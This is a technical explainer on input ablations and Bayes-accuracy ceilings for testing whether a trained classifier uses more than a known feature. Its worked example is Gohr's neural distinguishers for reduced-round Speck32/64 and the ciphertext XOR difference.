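# Testing Whether a Neural Classifier Uses More Than One Feature of Its Input

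## The question and the cipher example

An input ablation is an experiment to find out what a trained classifier bases its answers on. The experimenter removes part of the input, or overwrites it with random values, and measures how far accuracy falls. Researchers use this method on neural networks because the weights, often many thousands of numbers, are hard to interpret directly. *SoK*, a survey of neural networks in codebreaking by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, lists ablation of either the network or its input among the usual ways of explaining a network. Changing the input is simpler because it needs no access to the network's insides.

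The test is usually needed when people already know one feature that predicts the label, and roughly how accurately, but a network trained on the raw data does better. The network may have found a pattern that nobody had noticed. It may also be using the known feature more effectively than the earlier method did, or people may have underrated the feature from the start. A high score is consistent with all three explanations, but only the first would be a discovery about the data.

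A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Its accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly. With two labels and balanced classes, where each label applies to half the test examples, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Balance matters because a classifier that ignores x and always returns the same label would score 90% if 90% of the test examples had that label.

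A summary is a function T(x) that keeps the known feature of the input x and discards the rest. If x is a photograph and the feature is average brightness, T(x) is a single number, and a classifier that receives only T(x) cannot distinguish two photographs of equal brightness. The best possible accuracy of a summary, also called its Bayes accuracy, is the highest accuracy any classifier can reach from T(x) alone. The drop is the network's accuracy on the full input minus its accuracy after the ablation, in percentage points, so a network that goes from 80% to 72% has a drop of 8 points.

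An experimenter can ablate in two ways. A frozen ablation changes only the test inputs, not the trained network, and measures how much that particular network depends on the discarded part. The network still needs an input of the original shape, so the experimenter cannot give it T(x) alone and has to replace the discarded part with something, usually random values. In a retrained ablation, the experimenter trains a new network on the reduced input and can build it to take T(x) directly. This measures how well a network can do if it never had the discarded part. The two methods can produce quite different drops in performance, even for the same summary.

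### XOR and the cipher Speck

The main example comes from cryptography. Aron Gohr, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, introduced it in his CRYPTO 2019 conference paper, *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 Using Deep Learning*. The known feature is the XOR difference between two encrypted texts.

XOR, short for exclusive-or and written ⊕, compares two strings of bits position by position and gives a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. For example, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101, and the result is called the pair's difference. Sixteen ordered pairs of four-bit strings have this same difference, including 1111 and 0010. Because any string XORed with itself gives zeros, XORing the same string into both members of a pair doesn't change their difference. XORing 0101 into both members of the first pair gives 1110 and 0011, whose difference is still 1101.

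Speck is a block cipher, a function that uses a secret key to turn a block of bits (the plaintext) reversibly into another block of the same length (the ciphertext). Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues (2013), in *The Simon and Speck Families of Lightweight Block Ciphers*, designed it at the US National Security Agency for small, cheap devices. Speck32/64 is the smallest of its ten versions and encrypts 32 bits at a time under a 64-bit key. It splits the block into a left word l and a right word r of 16 bits each, then applies the same short round 22 times. Every round has its own 16-bit round key k, which the cipher derives from the main key, and computes new words l′ and r′:

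l′ = ((l ⋙ 7) + r mod 2¹⁶) ⊕ k

r′ = (r ⋘ 2) ⊕ l′

The arrows stand for rotation. The bits of l move seven places to the right, and those that drop off the end come back in on the left. The bits of r rotate two places to the left. Addition modulo 2¹⁶ keeps only the lowest 16 bits of the sum.

Speck reduced to five rounds is the same cipher stopped early, and the state after round five is the ciphertext. Cryptanalysts study reduced versions because each additional round weakens the statistical traces of the plaintext, and the round at which those traces disappear gives an idea of the cipher's safety margin. Gohr's networks work on versions with five to eight of the full 22 rounds.

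### What encryption does to a difference

In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts two plaintexts that have a chosen XOR difference, using the same key for both, and computes the XOR difference of the ciphertexts. If encryption were a randomly chosen permutation, every output difference would be equally likely. Gerault points out in *AI VS Cryptanalysts* that the distribution is uneven for an actual cipher, and differential cryptanalysis exploits that unevenness.

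Most steps in a round of Speck change the difference between two texts predictably. Rotation shifts the differing bits to new positions, and the round key cancels because it goes into both texts. Only the addition makes the output difference uncertain, because the carries depend on the values being added. For example, the four-bit numbers 0010 and 0011 differ only in their last bit, a difference of 0001. Adding 0000 to both leaves that difference unchanged, but adding 0001 to both gives 0011 and 0100, which differ by 0111.

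The topmost bit is an exception. Any carry from it falls outside the word, so changing the top bit of one number changes only the top bit of the sum. Gohr's plaintext difference uses this. It is 0x0040/0000 in hexadecimal (four bits per digit), which means the plaintexts differ in one bit of the left word and have the same right word. Rotation by seven places moves that bit to the top, so the difference after one round is 0x8000/8000 for every plaintext and key.

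The difference first becomes uncertain in round two, when the differing bit of the left word rotates to the middle, where it can set off carries. Half the time no further bit changes. A quarter of the time the change spreads by one place, an eighth of the time by two, and so on until the word ends. This gives exactly eight possible differences after two rounds. The most common, 0x8100/8102, occurs in half of all pairs on average, whereas two unrelated ciphertexts would show it about once in 4.3 billion pairs. Later rounds spread the probability over far more differences, but it evens out only gradually, and some unevenness is still measurable after eight rounds.

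A difference distribution table records these probabilities. For a function f on strings of b bits, the entry for input difference Δx and output difference Δy is

P(Δx → Δy) = (number of strings x with f(x) ⊕ f(x ⊕ Δx) = Δy) / 2ᵇ

Cryptanalysts normally compute such tables for small components of a cipher. Benamira, Gerault and colleagues explain in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* that the table for an entire cipher is usually too big to store. Even for a 32-bit block, it would have 2⁶⁴ entries. Gohr fixed the input difference, so he needed only one row, with 2³² entries. His program computes the row one round at a time, using the probabilities after each round to calculate the next. According to *deep speck*, Gohr's public code repository, computing up to eight rounds takes about 300 days of processor time and 70 gigabytes of memory, and the results take up about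 35 gigabytes per round.

The calculation makes the Markov assumption, which treats the values entering each round as freshly random, regardless of what happened in the previous round. Strictly, the row therefore describes a model of Speck rather than Speck itself. The model and the cipher agree exactly for the first two rounds, because a random plaintext supplies random values and the first round's difference is certain, but their agreement in later rounds needs to be checked.

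### Gohr's task and network

Gohr trained networks to detect whether a pair of ciphertexts came from plaintexts with the fixed difference. To make a real pair, one draws a key and a plaintext at random, XORs 0x0040/0000 into the plaintext to get a second plaintext, and encrypts both. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes making a random pair the same way, except that a new random plaintext replaces the second one before encryption. Half of the examples are real and half are random. A network trained on this task is called a neural distinguisher.

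Real and random pairs both consist of Speck encryptions, so learning to recognise Speck's output would not help to tell them apart. Examining one ciphertext alone would not help either. Encryption under a given key is one-to-one, so a uniformly random plaintext yields a uniformly random ciphertext, and this holds for each member of both kinds of pair. Any difference between the classes must therefore lie in the relation between the two ciphertexts.

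The network receives both ciphertexts, C and C′, in full (64 bits) rather than their difference, so it could be using more than the difference. Knowing C and C′ is equivalent to knowing C and the difference C ⊕ C′, since either pair can be computed from the other. The summary T(C, C′) = C ⊕ C′ keeps 32 bits and discards the other 32, the value of C. That value is independent of the difference in a random pair but may depend on it in a real pair, because carries make the difference that comes out of an addition depend on the numbers that went in. A network that does better than the difference alone allows must be using some dependence of this kind.

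The network arranges the 64 bits as a grid of four rows, one for each 16-bit word. Its first layer combines the four bits in each column, so later layers can compute the XOR of any two bits in the same column. One to ten residual blocks follow. Each has two convolutional layers that mix neighbouring columns and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. Three fully connected layers then produce a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more means "real". Benamira and colleagues count roughly 100,000 parameters in the whole network, which is tiny by current standards.

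The network was nonetheless more accurate than a classifier that looks up the difference in the table. *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, a set of slides on the work (Gohr, 2019), reports accuracies of 92.9% for the network and 91.1% for the table classifier at five rounds, and the network stays ahead by varying margins through eight rounds. The surprise is the network's accuracy at a given number of rounds. Networks of this type have shown no clear advantage over the best classical analyses in the number of rounds they can reach, according to *On the Mismatch between Neural-Discovered Differential-Linear Features and Long-Round Distinguisher Construction* (Peyrin, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

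### Why the case suits the test

An ordinary computer can generate a few million pairs in a few seconds. For five to seven rounds, Gohr's network became more accurate than the table after a few minutes of training on one graphics card. Xiong and colleagues used ten million pairs and repeated their whole experiment ten times. The labels contain no errors, because the experimenter chooses which kind each pair will be before generating it, and using fresh pairs for each test ensures that the network hasn't memorised them. Large test sets also make small drops in accuracy detectable. On a million pairs, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.05 percentage points, while the gap between the network and the table at five rounds is 1.8 points.

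The repository includes trained networks for all four round counts, so a frozen ablation can start without training. These are small versions with a single residual block, and their accuracy at five and six rounds is slightly below the figures in Gohr's paper. Anyone measuring a drop in accuracy should therefore measure the starting accuracy too, rather than take it from the paper.

The summary in the cipher example, the XOR difference, has only one definition, whereas researchers testing whether an image classifier relies on texture must first decide what counts as texture, and may decide differently. An experimenter can therefore hold the XOR difference fixed while scrambling everything else. Gohr did this by XORing one random string into both ciphertexts of a real pair, and found that the trained network could still tell the altered pairs from unaltered ones. The retrained form of the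 test is just as easy to arrange, and Peyrin and colleagues did so by training networks that receive only the difference.

Unlike nearly every other dataset, Speck has a table that lists how likely each difference is in a real pair. In a random pair, all differences are practically equally likely. A classifier that sees only the difference can do no better than choose the likelier class each time, so its best possible accuracy can be calculated, subject to the Markov assumption. Without such a table, researchers have to estimate that ceiling by training a network on the summary and hoping it learned everything it could. But a network can miss information that is in the data. At eight rounds, ordinary training failed, and Gohr's network did better than guessing only after he trained it in stages.

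Anyone who runs an ablation on Speck can also compare the result with an explanation that did not come from ablation. In *Survey* (an updated edition of *SoK*), Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues counted 238 works citing Gohr's paper by February 2025, 71 of them about neural distinguishers, and several groups have analyzed the networks by other methods. In *Local Constraints Behind Fourier Analysis of Neural Distinguishers for SPECK32/64*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trace the strongest patterns in a network trained on full ciphertext pairs to the cipher's last addition. Some of those patterns involve only the difference between the ciphertexts, while others depend on their actual values.

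## Stating the claim and what accuracy can prove about it

Suppose a network beats the best that people could do with a known feature T(x) of the input. The claim that it "has learned more than the feature" can then be read in three ways, and each needs different evidence. It can mean that the full input carries information about the label that T(x) lacks. It can mean that this particular trained network uses some of that information. Many readers will also assume that the network uses T(x) itself and something else as well.

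### Claims about the data and claims about the network

Whether the input holds more than T(x) depends on the data, not on any trained network. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, similarly define a feature's importance as the best possible performance with all features minus the best possible without it. They contrast this with measuring how much a fixed algorithm uses a feature, and point out that a very predictive feature can look unimportant because the algorithm barely uses it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses the term "model reliance" for how much a given model relies on a feature, to avoid the ambiguity of "importance". Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same ambiguity in Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction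 among the features. They argue that which version is right depends on the application, and a different one did better in each of their two examples, credit risk and biological discovery.

Any predictor that does better than T(x) allows shows that the input holds more than T(x), even if that predictor is not the network under study. Showing that the input holds nothing more is much harder. It requires an argument about how the data arise, because repeated failures to find such a predictor may only mean that the methods were weak.

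Evidence that a particular network uses the extra information has to come from that network's own answers. "Uses" here means that among inputs with the same T(x), the network's answers still vary with the label. Sensitivity to something outside T(x) is not enough, because an image classifier's answers can change with camera noise that carries no information about the label.

Whether the network uses T(x) is a causal question. The direct test is to change T(x), keep the rest of the input the same and see whether the network's answers change. *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes influence on a system's outward behaviour from influence on its other internal parts, and notes that outward influence is easier to measure and requires fewer assumptions about the internals. An input ablation measures outward influence, but the experimenter has to specify what "the rest" of the input is. In a Speck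 pair, altering C′ while keeping C and altering C while keeping C′ can both change the XOR difference, but they are different interventions.

Researchers often use a shortcut called probing, training a small classifier to read T(x) off the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that T(x) is present inside the network but not that it affects the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example. A network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the unit holding the full total and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe would recover i + j perfectly from its unit, but overwriting that unit would leave the output unchanged.

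The same gap appears in practice. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes work by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed a property from a model's internal representation and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read the property and how much the property mattered to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends the same kind of intervention for linking information inside a network to what the network does.

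### The best possible accuracy, as a formula

Accuracy can settle some of these questions without any intervention, provided there is a ceiling to compare it with. Let X be a randomly drawn input and Y its label. Among all inputs whose summary has the value t, a classifier that knows only t can do no better than name the most probable label, and it is then right with that label's probability. The best possible accuracy of the summary is the average of this over all inputs:

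A*(T) = E[max_y P(y | T(X))]

Here E stands for the average, and max_y picks the label y with the highest probability.

Suppose the task is to tell outdoor photographs from indoor ones, and T(x) records only whether a photograph is bright or dark. 40% of the photographs are bright, and 80% of those were taken outdoors. The other 60% are dark, and 30% of those were taken outdoors. The best rule answers "outdoor" for bright photographs and "indoor" for dark ones, which is right for 80% of the first group and 70% of the second. So A*(T) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74.

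With two balanced classes, the formula has a simpler form. Let P₁(t) be the probability of the value t in one class and P₀(t) its probability in the other. Each class makes up half of the data, so

A*(T) = Σ max(½P₁(t), ½P₀(t)),

where the sum runs over all values t. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them. Because P₁ and P₀ each add up to 1, the half-sums come to ½ in total, and the gaps give the rest:

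A*(T) = ½ + ½ TV, where TV = ½ Σ |P₁(t) − P₀(t)|

TV is the total variation distance between the summary's distributions in the two classes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical, so one can only guess, and 1 when no value occurs in both classes. In the photograph example, the classes are balanced. Bright pictures make up 64% of the outdoor class and 16% of the indoor class, so TV is 0.48 and the formula again gives 0.74.

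Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, derives the same identity for the error rate, ½(1 − TV), and extends it to unbalanced classes by weighting each distribution by its class's share of the data. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) lists the balanced version as folklore. Nielsen notes that the exact error is often intractable. It can, however, be computed for the XOR difference in Speck.

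### What a score above the ceiling proves

Suppose a network's answer depends on x only through T(x). Then it gives the same answer g(t) to every input with T(x) = t. It is right on those inputs with probability P(g(t) | t), which is at most max_y P(y | t). Averaging over all t shows that the network's accuracy is at most A*(T).

The argument also covers a network whose answers vary with the rest of the input in a way unrelated to the label once T(x) is known. Let q(y | t) be how often such a network answers y on inputs with summary t. On those inputs, it is right with probability Σ q(y | t) P(y | t), summed over the labels. This is a weighted average of the label probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Neither reacting to noise nor breaking ties at random therefore improves accuracy.

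A network whose accuracy exceeds A*(T) must therefore be using information about the label that T(x) does not contain, so the input must contain such information. Gohr's network is an example, because its accuracy exceeds the ceiling calculated for the XOR difference. The proof is a simple case of a general result about garbling, which means passing data through a process that can lose or scramble information but has no other access to the truth. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) explains that garbling the data can never reduce the lowest risk (expected loss) that a decision maker can achieve. Computing T(x) and discarding x is one way of garbling x.

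The comparison is valid only if the accuracy and the ceiling refer to the same distribution of inputs, with the same class balance, and the accuracy exceeds the ceiling by more than the sampling error. The ceiling must also be A*(T) itself or a number known to be at least as high, which rules out the score of a second network trained on T(x).

Williamson and colleagues show that when both best accuracies are estimated from data, the usual confidence intervals for their difference are invalid if the true difference is zero, which is the case a sceptic cares about. To fix this, they estimate the two accuracies on separate parts of the data. They also suggest testing whether the difference exceeds a chosen threshold rather than zero, since a large enough sample will make even a trivial difference statistically significant.

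A score above the ceiling does not show that the network uses T(x). Suppose T(x) is a single bit that matches the label 90% of the time, and x contains another bit that matches it 95% of the time. A network that copies the better bit scores 95%, above A*(T) = 90%, without using T(x).

A score below the ceiling also does not show that the network is limited to T(x). If the other bit matches the label only 60% of the time, a network that copies it scores 60%, far below the ceiling, even though it uses only information outside T(x). A half-trained network is a more realistic case. If the ceiling is 91%, such a network might reach 85% through crude use of T(x) and gain another 3 points from the rest of the input. Its score of 88% is still below the ceiling because it uses T(x) poorly, so the score does not reveal that it also uses the rest of the input.

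Falling short in this way is common, and more training does not always fix it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. The transformers reached the theoretical optimum when predicting the final row from the starting row, but a gap remained when they predicted the starting row from the final one.

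### Information that never changes the answer

Even a perfectly trained network can use information beyond T(x) and score exactly A*(T). Suppose the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the input consists of two bits. The strong bit matches the label with probability 0.9 and the weak bit with probability 0.6, and for a given label, errors in one are independent of errors in the other. T(x) is the strong bit, so A*(T) is 0.9. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities:

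| Strong bit | Weak bit | Share of inputs | Probability that the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29% | 93.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 21% | 85.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 21% | 14.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 29% | 6.9% |

In every row, the strong bit indicates the more probable label. The odds in its favour are 9 to 1 before the weak bit is considered, and a weak bit that disagrees divides them by only 1.5. It would take six independent weak bits, all disagreeing with the strong bit, to overturn it. The weak bit should therefore change a classifier's confidence but not its answer, so the best accuracy from both bits is still 0.9. A network that uses the weak bit perfectly would give the same answers on every test set as a network that doesn't use it.

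Information theory has a measure that does register the weak bit. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, which is 1 bit for a fair coin, and H(Y | T) is the average uncertainty that remains once T(x) is known. The conditional mutual information is the further reduction from seeing the whole input:

I(Y; X | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | X)

I(Y; X | T) is zero exactly when x provides no information about the label beyond T(x), so "the input holds more than T(x)" means that I(Y; X | T) > 0. In the example, knowing the strong bit leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the label, and knowing both bits leaves 0.458, so the weak bit adds 0.0105 bits. Alone, the weak bit provides 0.029 bits, but the strong bit already provides much of that information.

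An experimenter can look for this gain using log-loss, which is the average over test examples of −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Confident mistakes have a high loss, and a prediction of 50% has a loss of 1 bit. A network that depends only on T(x) cannot have an expected log-loss below H(Y | T), so a network with a lower expected log-loss is using more than T(x). In the two-bit example, where accuracy would not change, 10,000 test examples would be enough to detect the improvement in log-loss, because its standard error would be about 0.0017 bits, a sixth of the improvement.

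Accuracy and information can even rank two features in opposite orders. *A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (Naghibi, Hoffmann and Pfister, 2014) compares two binary features for a task with balanced classes. The first is always positive in the positive class and positive half the time in the negative class. The second is positive for 90% of the positive class and negative for 70% of the negative class. The first feature carries slightly more information about the class, 0.31 bits against just under 0.30, but classifying by it alone produces more errors, 25% against 20%.

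*Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (Beraha, Metelli et al., 2019) proves that discarding features raises the lowest possible error rate by at most √(2I), where I is the conditional mutual information of the discarded features in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Discarding features that hold almost no information therefore can't reduce accuracy much. But a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the discarded features held little information. For the weak bit, the bound allows a loss of up to 12 percentage points, while the actual loss is zero.

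Log-loss has a weakness too, because it depends on how well a network's probabilities match reality. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, trained four language models for ten passes over a dataset. By the end, overfitting had raised test log-loss considerably, but accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had become less certain of the correct labels well before they started choosing wrong ones. An overconfident network may therefore have a log-loss above H(Y | T) even though its accuracy is above A*(T). Beating either limit can prove that a network uses more than T(x), but failing to beat one or both does not prove that it uses only T(x).

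### What a limited learner can use

The ceilings so far have assumed a classifier with unlimited computing power. Such a classifier could decrypt a Speck pair under all 2⁶⁴ keys, count the keys that give plaintexts with the fixed difference, and use that count to compute the exact probability that the pair is real. The ciphertexts contain all of that information, but no practical network could extract it this way.

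Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a learner. Let V be the set of predictors available to it, such as all linear models or all networks of a certain design. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log-loss that any member of V can reach when it receives x, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without any input. The usable information is the difference:

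I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. For a limited V, one can estimate it by training one model with the input and another without the input. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks as the dataset grows and that simpler sets of predictors allow tighter guarantees.

The data processing inequality guarantees that no function of x can carry more information about the label than x does, but a function of x can carry more usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text, so the encrypted and decrypted versions contain the same information about the message's topic. However, a program that classifies English text can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted.

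XOR shows the same effect in a case small enough to calculate. Take two random bits c and c′, and let the label be c ⊕ c′. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations right, for an accuracy of 75%. Logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability, can do no better than predict 50% every time, so the usable information is zero. With c ⊕ c′ as its input, it gets every case right, and the usable information is the full 1 bit. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore warn against treating the full input's usable information as an upper limit for transformed versions of it. A network trained on T(x) may outperform one trained on x, which would make the drop from a retrained ablation negative.

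The opposite error is more serious for anyone hoping to claim a discovery. A learner may do better on the full input than on the summary even when the input contains no more information. Beraha and colleagues describe a case in which the two features are a random number Z and e^Z, and the target is a weighted sum of them. If the summary is Z, the second feature adds no information, because anyone who knows Z can calculate e^Z. But a linear model cannot compute e^Z from Z, so it predicts the target badly from Z alone, though perfectly from both features. An experimenter who trained one linear model on each version would see a large drop in performance and might wrongly conclude that the data contained information beyond Z.

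A score above A*(T) is stronger evidence than a score above a second trained network. A*(T) is the highest accuracy that any calculation on T(x) can reach, so extra computation on T(x) cannot explain a score above it. The second network's score reflects only the calculations that network learned to perform. If the network trained on x scores higher than the second network, x may hold more information than T(x), or it may present the same information in a form that is easier to learn from.

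Subtracting the scores of two separately trained models can also give a negative number for a representation that adds information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Because most words are unambiguous, this representation alone would score worse than the baseline, which here is the plain word. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one model on the baseline together with the representation, and another on the baseline together with a string of zeros. The difference between their scores estimates the conditional usable information.

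Conditioning on the model's input layer can change a finding. In the language model ELMo, the older method gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first of two layers and 0.16 for the second. Conditioning gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent loss between layers. The equivalent for an input ablation is to give one network both x and T(x), and the other T(x) and zeros. The network with the full input then can't do worse merely because it failed to compute T(x) itself.

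Conditioning does not solve the problem with Z and e^Z. A linear model that receives both will still beat one that receives Z and a zero in place of e^Z, so the conditional usable information is positive even though the conditional mutual information is zero. Training a more powerful learner on the summary, such as a network able to approximate e^Z from Z, can expose the difference. It would close the gap, and the experimenter would know that the advantage came from having e^Z already computed rather than from extra information in the input.

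## Finding the best accuracy the feature alone can give

For Speck, A*(T) can be calculated from a table or estimated with a network trained on the difference alone, and comparing the two results shows how far the estimate falls short.

### Calculating the ceiling for Speck

Different plaintexts never give the same ciphertext under one key, so a random pair has 2³² − 1 possible differences. Benamira and colleagues therefore write Gohr's table classifier as a single comparison. It labels a pair "real" if the difference distribution table gives the observed difference a probability above 1/(2³² − 1), and "random" otherwise.

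After two rounds, a real pair can have only one of eight differences, all far above the threshold, so this rule is wrong only when a random pair happens to have one of them, which happens for about two random pairs in a billion. By five rounds, the two classes overlap enough that errors are common. The following figures are percentages. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real pairs that a classifier labels "real", the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of random pairs that it labels "random", and accuracy is the average of the two.

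| Rounds | Difference table: accuracy | TPR | TNR | Full-input network: accuracy | TPR | TNR | Difference-only network: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1 | 87.7 | 94.7 | 92.9 | 90.4 | 95.4 | 90.6 |
| 6 | 75.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 | 78.8 | 72.4 | 85.3 | 75.4 |
| 7 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 64.0 | 61.6 | 53.3 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| 8 | 51.2 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 51.4 | 51.9 | 50.8 | not reported |

Gohr produced the results for the table and the full-input network, and Benamira and colleagues trained the difference-only networks. The full-input network is more accurate than the table by 1.8 percentage points at five rounds, 3.0 at six, 2.5 at seven and 0.2 at eight. At seven rounds, it correctly classifies slightly fewer real pairs than the table, so its whole advantage comes from correctly classifying more random pairs.

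The rates also show how quickly the cipher spreads out the differences. Every difference is equally likely in a random pair, so a TNR of 94.7% at five rounds means that 5.3% of all differences, about 228 million, lie above the threshold. Those differences account for 87.7% of real pairs. At eight rounds, the rule accepts 47.3% of all differences, but they account for only 49.6% of real pairs.

### How far to trust the table

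A real pair can reach the same output difference by many routes, called trails, each of which specifies the difference after every round. An entry in the table is the sum of their probabilities:

P(Δ₀ → Δᵣ) = Σ P(Δ₀ → Δ₁) × P(Δ₁ → Δ₂) × … × P(Δᵣ₋₁ → Δᵣ)

The sum runs over all possible intermediate differences Δ₁ to Δᵣ₋₁. Multiplying the one-round probabilities relies on the Markov assumption. *Automatic Search for the Best Trails in ARX* uses the same assumption to find the most probable trails in Speck, and warns that where a cipher violates it, the best trail's probability under some keys may differ significantly from the calculated one.

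Speck does not satisfy the assumption exactly. XORing the two new words of a round gives l′ ⊕ r′ = r ⋘ 2, which does not contain the key. The word r was an input to the addition whose carries determined the new difference, so some information about those carries passes into the next round without being randomised.

If the model puts a share ε of the real pairs' probability on the wrong differences, a rule based on it loses at most ε in accuracy compared with the true best rule. This is because the rule chooses the wrong class only for differences where the model's error is at least as large as the gap between the classes. For this error to explain the network's lead, the model would have to misplace at least 1.8% of the probability at five rounds, 3.0% at six and 2.5% at seven, but only 0.2% at eight.

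The eight-round lead is therefore the least secure. It is twice the 0.1-point margin of error that Gohr gives for the network, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but a small flaw in the model could. Readers can start checking the model with *deep speck*, which includes a program that tests several of Gohr's claims about the five-round distribution in less than a day on an ordinary computer. They can use the program's output to compare the model's predictions with those of the five-round network.

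### Training a network on the difference

Benamira and colleagues trained networks on the ciphertext difference alone because they considered it unfair to compare Gohr's network, which receives both ciphertexts, with a table that receives only their difference. Their objection is a good one when comparing how well networks and tables use the same data. It doesn't apply when testing whether the input holds more than the difference, because that test depends on giving the network more than the table.

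Their networks were slightly less accurate than the table at five, six and seven rounds, which is also some evidence in favour of the table. The networks learned from pairs produced by the actual cipher, so if the Markov model had seriously understated the ceiling, one of them might have been more accurate than the table.

The accuracy of a retrained network is only a lower bound on A*(T), so subtracting it from the full-input network's accuracy tends to exaggerate the advantage. At seven rounds, the full-input network beats the difference-only network by 3.3 points but the table by 2.5, so the retrained baseline makes the advantage look about a third larger than it is. At five rounds, the apparent advantage is 2.3 points instead of 1.8, and at six it is 3.4 instead of 3.0.

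An error of this size can produce a false discovery. If a seven-round network had scored 58.8%, half a point above the difference-only network, someone without the table might have concluded that it was using more than the difference, even though 58.8% is below the 59.1% ceiling for a network that sees only differences.

The baseline's accuracy depends on how it is trained. In *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis*, Bao, Lu and colleagues also trained a six-round network whose only usable input was the difference. It reached 75.58% accuracy, closing roughly half of the gap between Benamira's network (75.4%) and the table (75.8%). At seven rounds, Gohr found that a more computationally intensive training scheme significantly improved the full-input network. Benamira and colleagues used as many training pairs as Gohr, but that doesn't guarantee that their network was trained equally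 well.

Wang, Wang and Sun (2024), in *Investigating and Enhancing the Neural Distinguisher for Differential Cryptanalysis*, examined whether a difference-only network works the same way as the table. They trained difference-only and pair-input networks of the same basic design, with one residual block, for 30 passes over ten million examples. The difference-only networks' accuracy, TPR and TNR were within one percentage point of the table's for five to seven rounds.

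Their individual answers were less similar. The table's rule switches from "random" to "real" at a probability of about 2⁻³². Wang and colleagues checked 10,000 of the rarer differences at five rounds and found that the network classified as real all those with a probability above 2⁻²⁹, none below 2⁻³⁵, and only some in between. Such mistakes can have little effect on accuracy, because each one lowers it by only half the gap between the difference's probabilities in the two classes, which is small near the threshold. A retrained network can therefore come close to A*(T) without having learned the best rule.

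The pair-input networks were more accurate, and their threshold ranges were nearly the same. Wang and colleagues shuffled one bit position at a time across the test examples and found that the two kinds of network relied on the same bits, but at five rounds the difference-input network depended more heavily on a few of them, such as the second and the sixteenth. Wang and colleagues suggest that the simpler input made those bits easier to learn from. If so, a network trained on T(x) may use T(x) better than the original network does, which would make it a useful baseline even though it falls short of the best accuracy T(x) alone can give.

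### When nobody can calculate the ceiling

If T(x) has few possible values, an experimenter can count how often each one occurs, which can give a better lower bound than training a neural network. Benamira and colleagues did this for a miniature version of the cipher AES with 16-bit blocks, which has 65,536 possible differences. A table they built from 32,768 pairs classified three-round ciphertexts with 62.3% accuracy, while a neural network trained on the same number of pairs reached 61.0%.

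The counts and the test examples must come from separate samples. Suppose two classes are both uniform over the 4.3 billion possible differences, so the best possible accuracy is 50%, and we draw ten million differences from each. Only about one observed value in 430 would occur in both samples, so the classes would look almost completely separate, and putting the raw counts into the formula for A*(T) would give 99.9%. Testing the same table of counts on new examples would give about 50%.

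Most features of images or text have too many values to count, so the best accuracy has to be estimated by training a network on T(x). That network should get the same search over learning rates, sizes and training schedules as the original network, because these choices can matter. Gerault and colleagues report accuracies from 59.6% for a heavily pruned network to 61.8% for an ordinary convolutional one, among seven-round Speck networks that received a single ciphertext pair and trained on 20 million ciphertexts. That 2.2-point spread is nearly as large as the full-input network's advantage over the table.

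Too little training data can also make the baseline too low. One seven-round network in the survey trained on differences with a tenth of the usual data, overfitted heavily and scored 53.1%. Using a score like that as the baseline would inflate the advantage from 2.5 points to 8.5. One can check for this by training the baseline on increasingly large samples. If its accuracy is still rising, the best accuracy the feature alone can give is probably higher than the latest score.

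Trying several architectures and random seeds also helps. Each resulting accuracy is a lower bound on the best the feature alone can give, so the highest is more informative than the average. But the highest of many noisy scores may be high by luck, so the experimenter should choose the best classifier on one dataset and measure its accuracy on another. Gohr trained on ten million examples, used a million others to choose the best version from 200 passes, and then tested that version on several new sets of a million.

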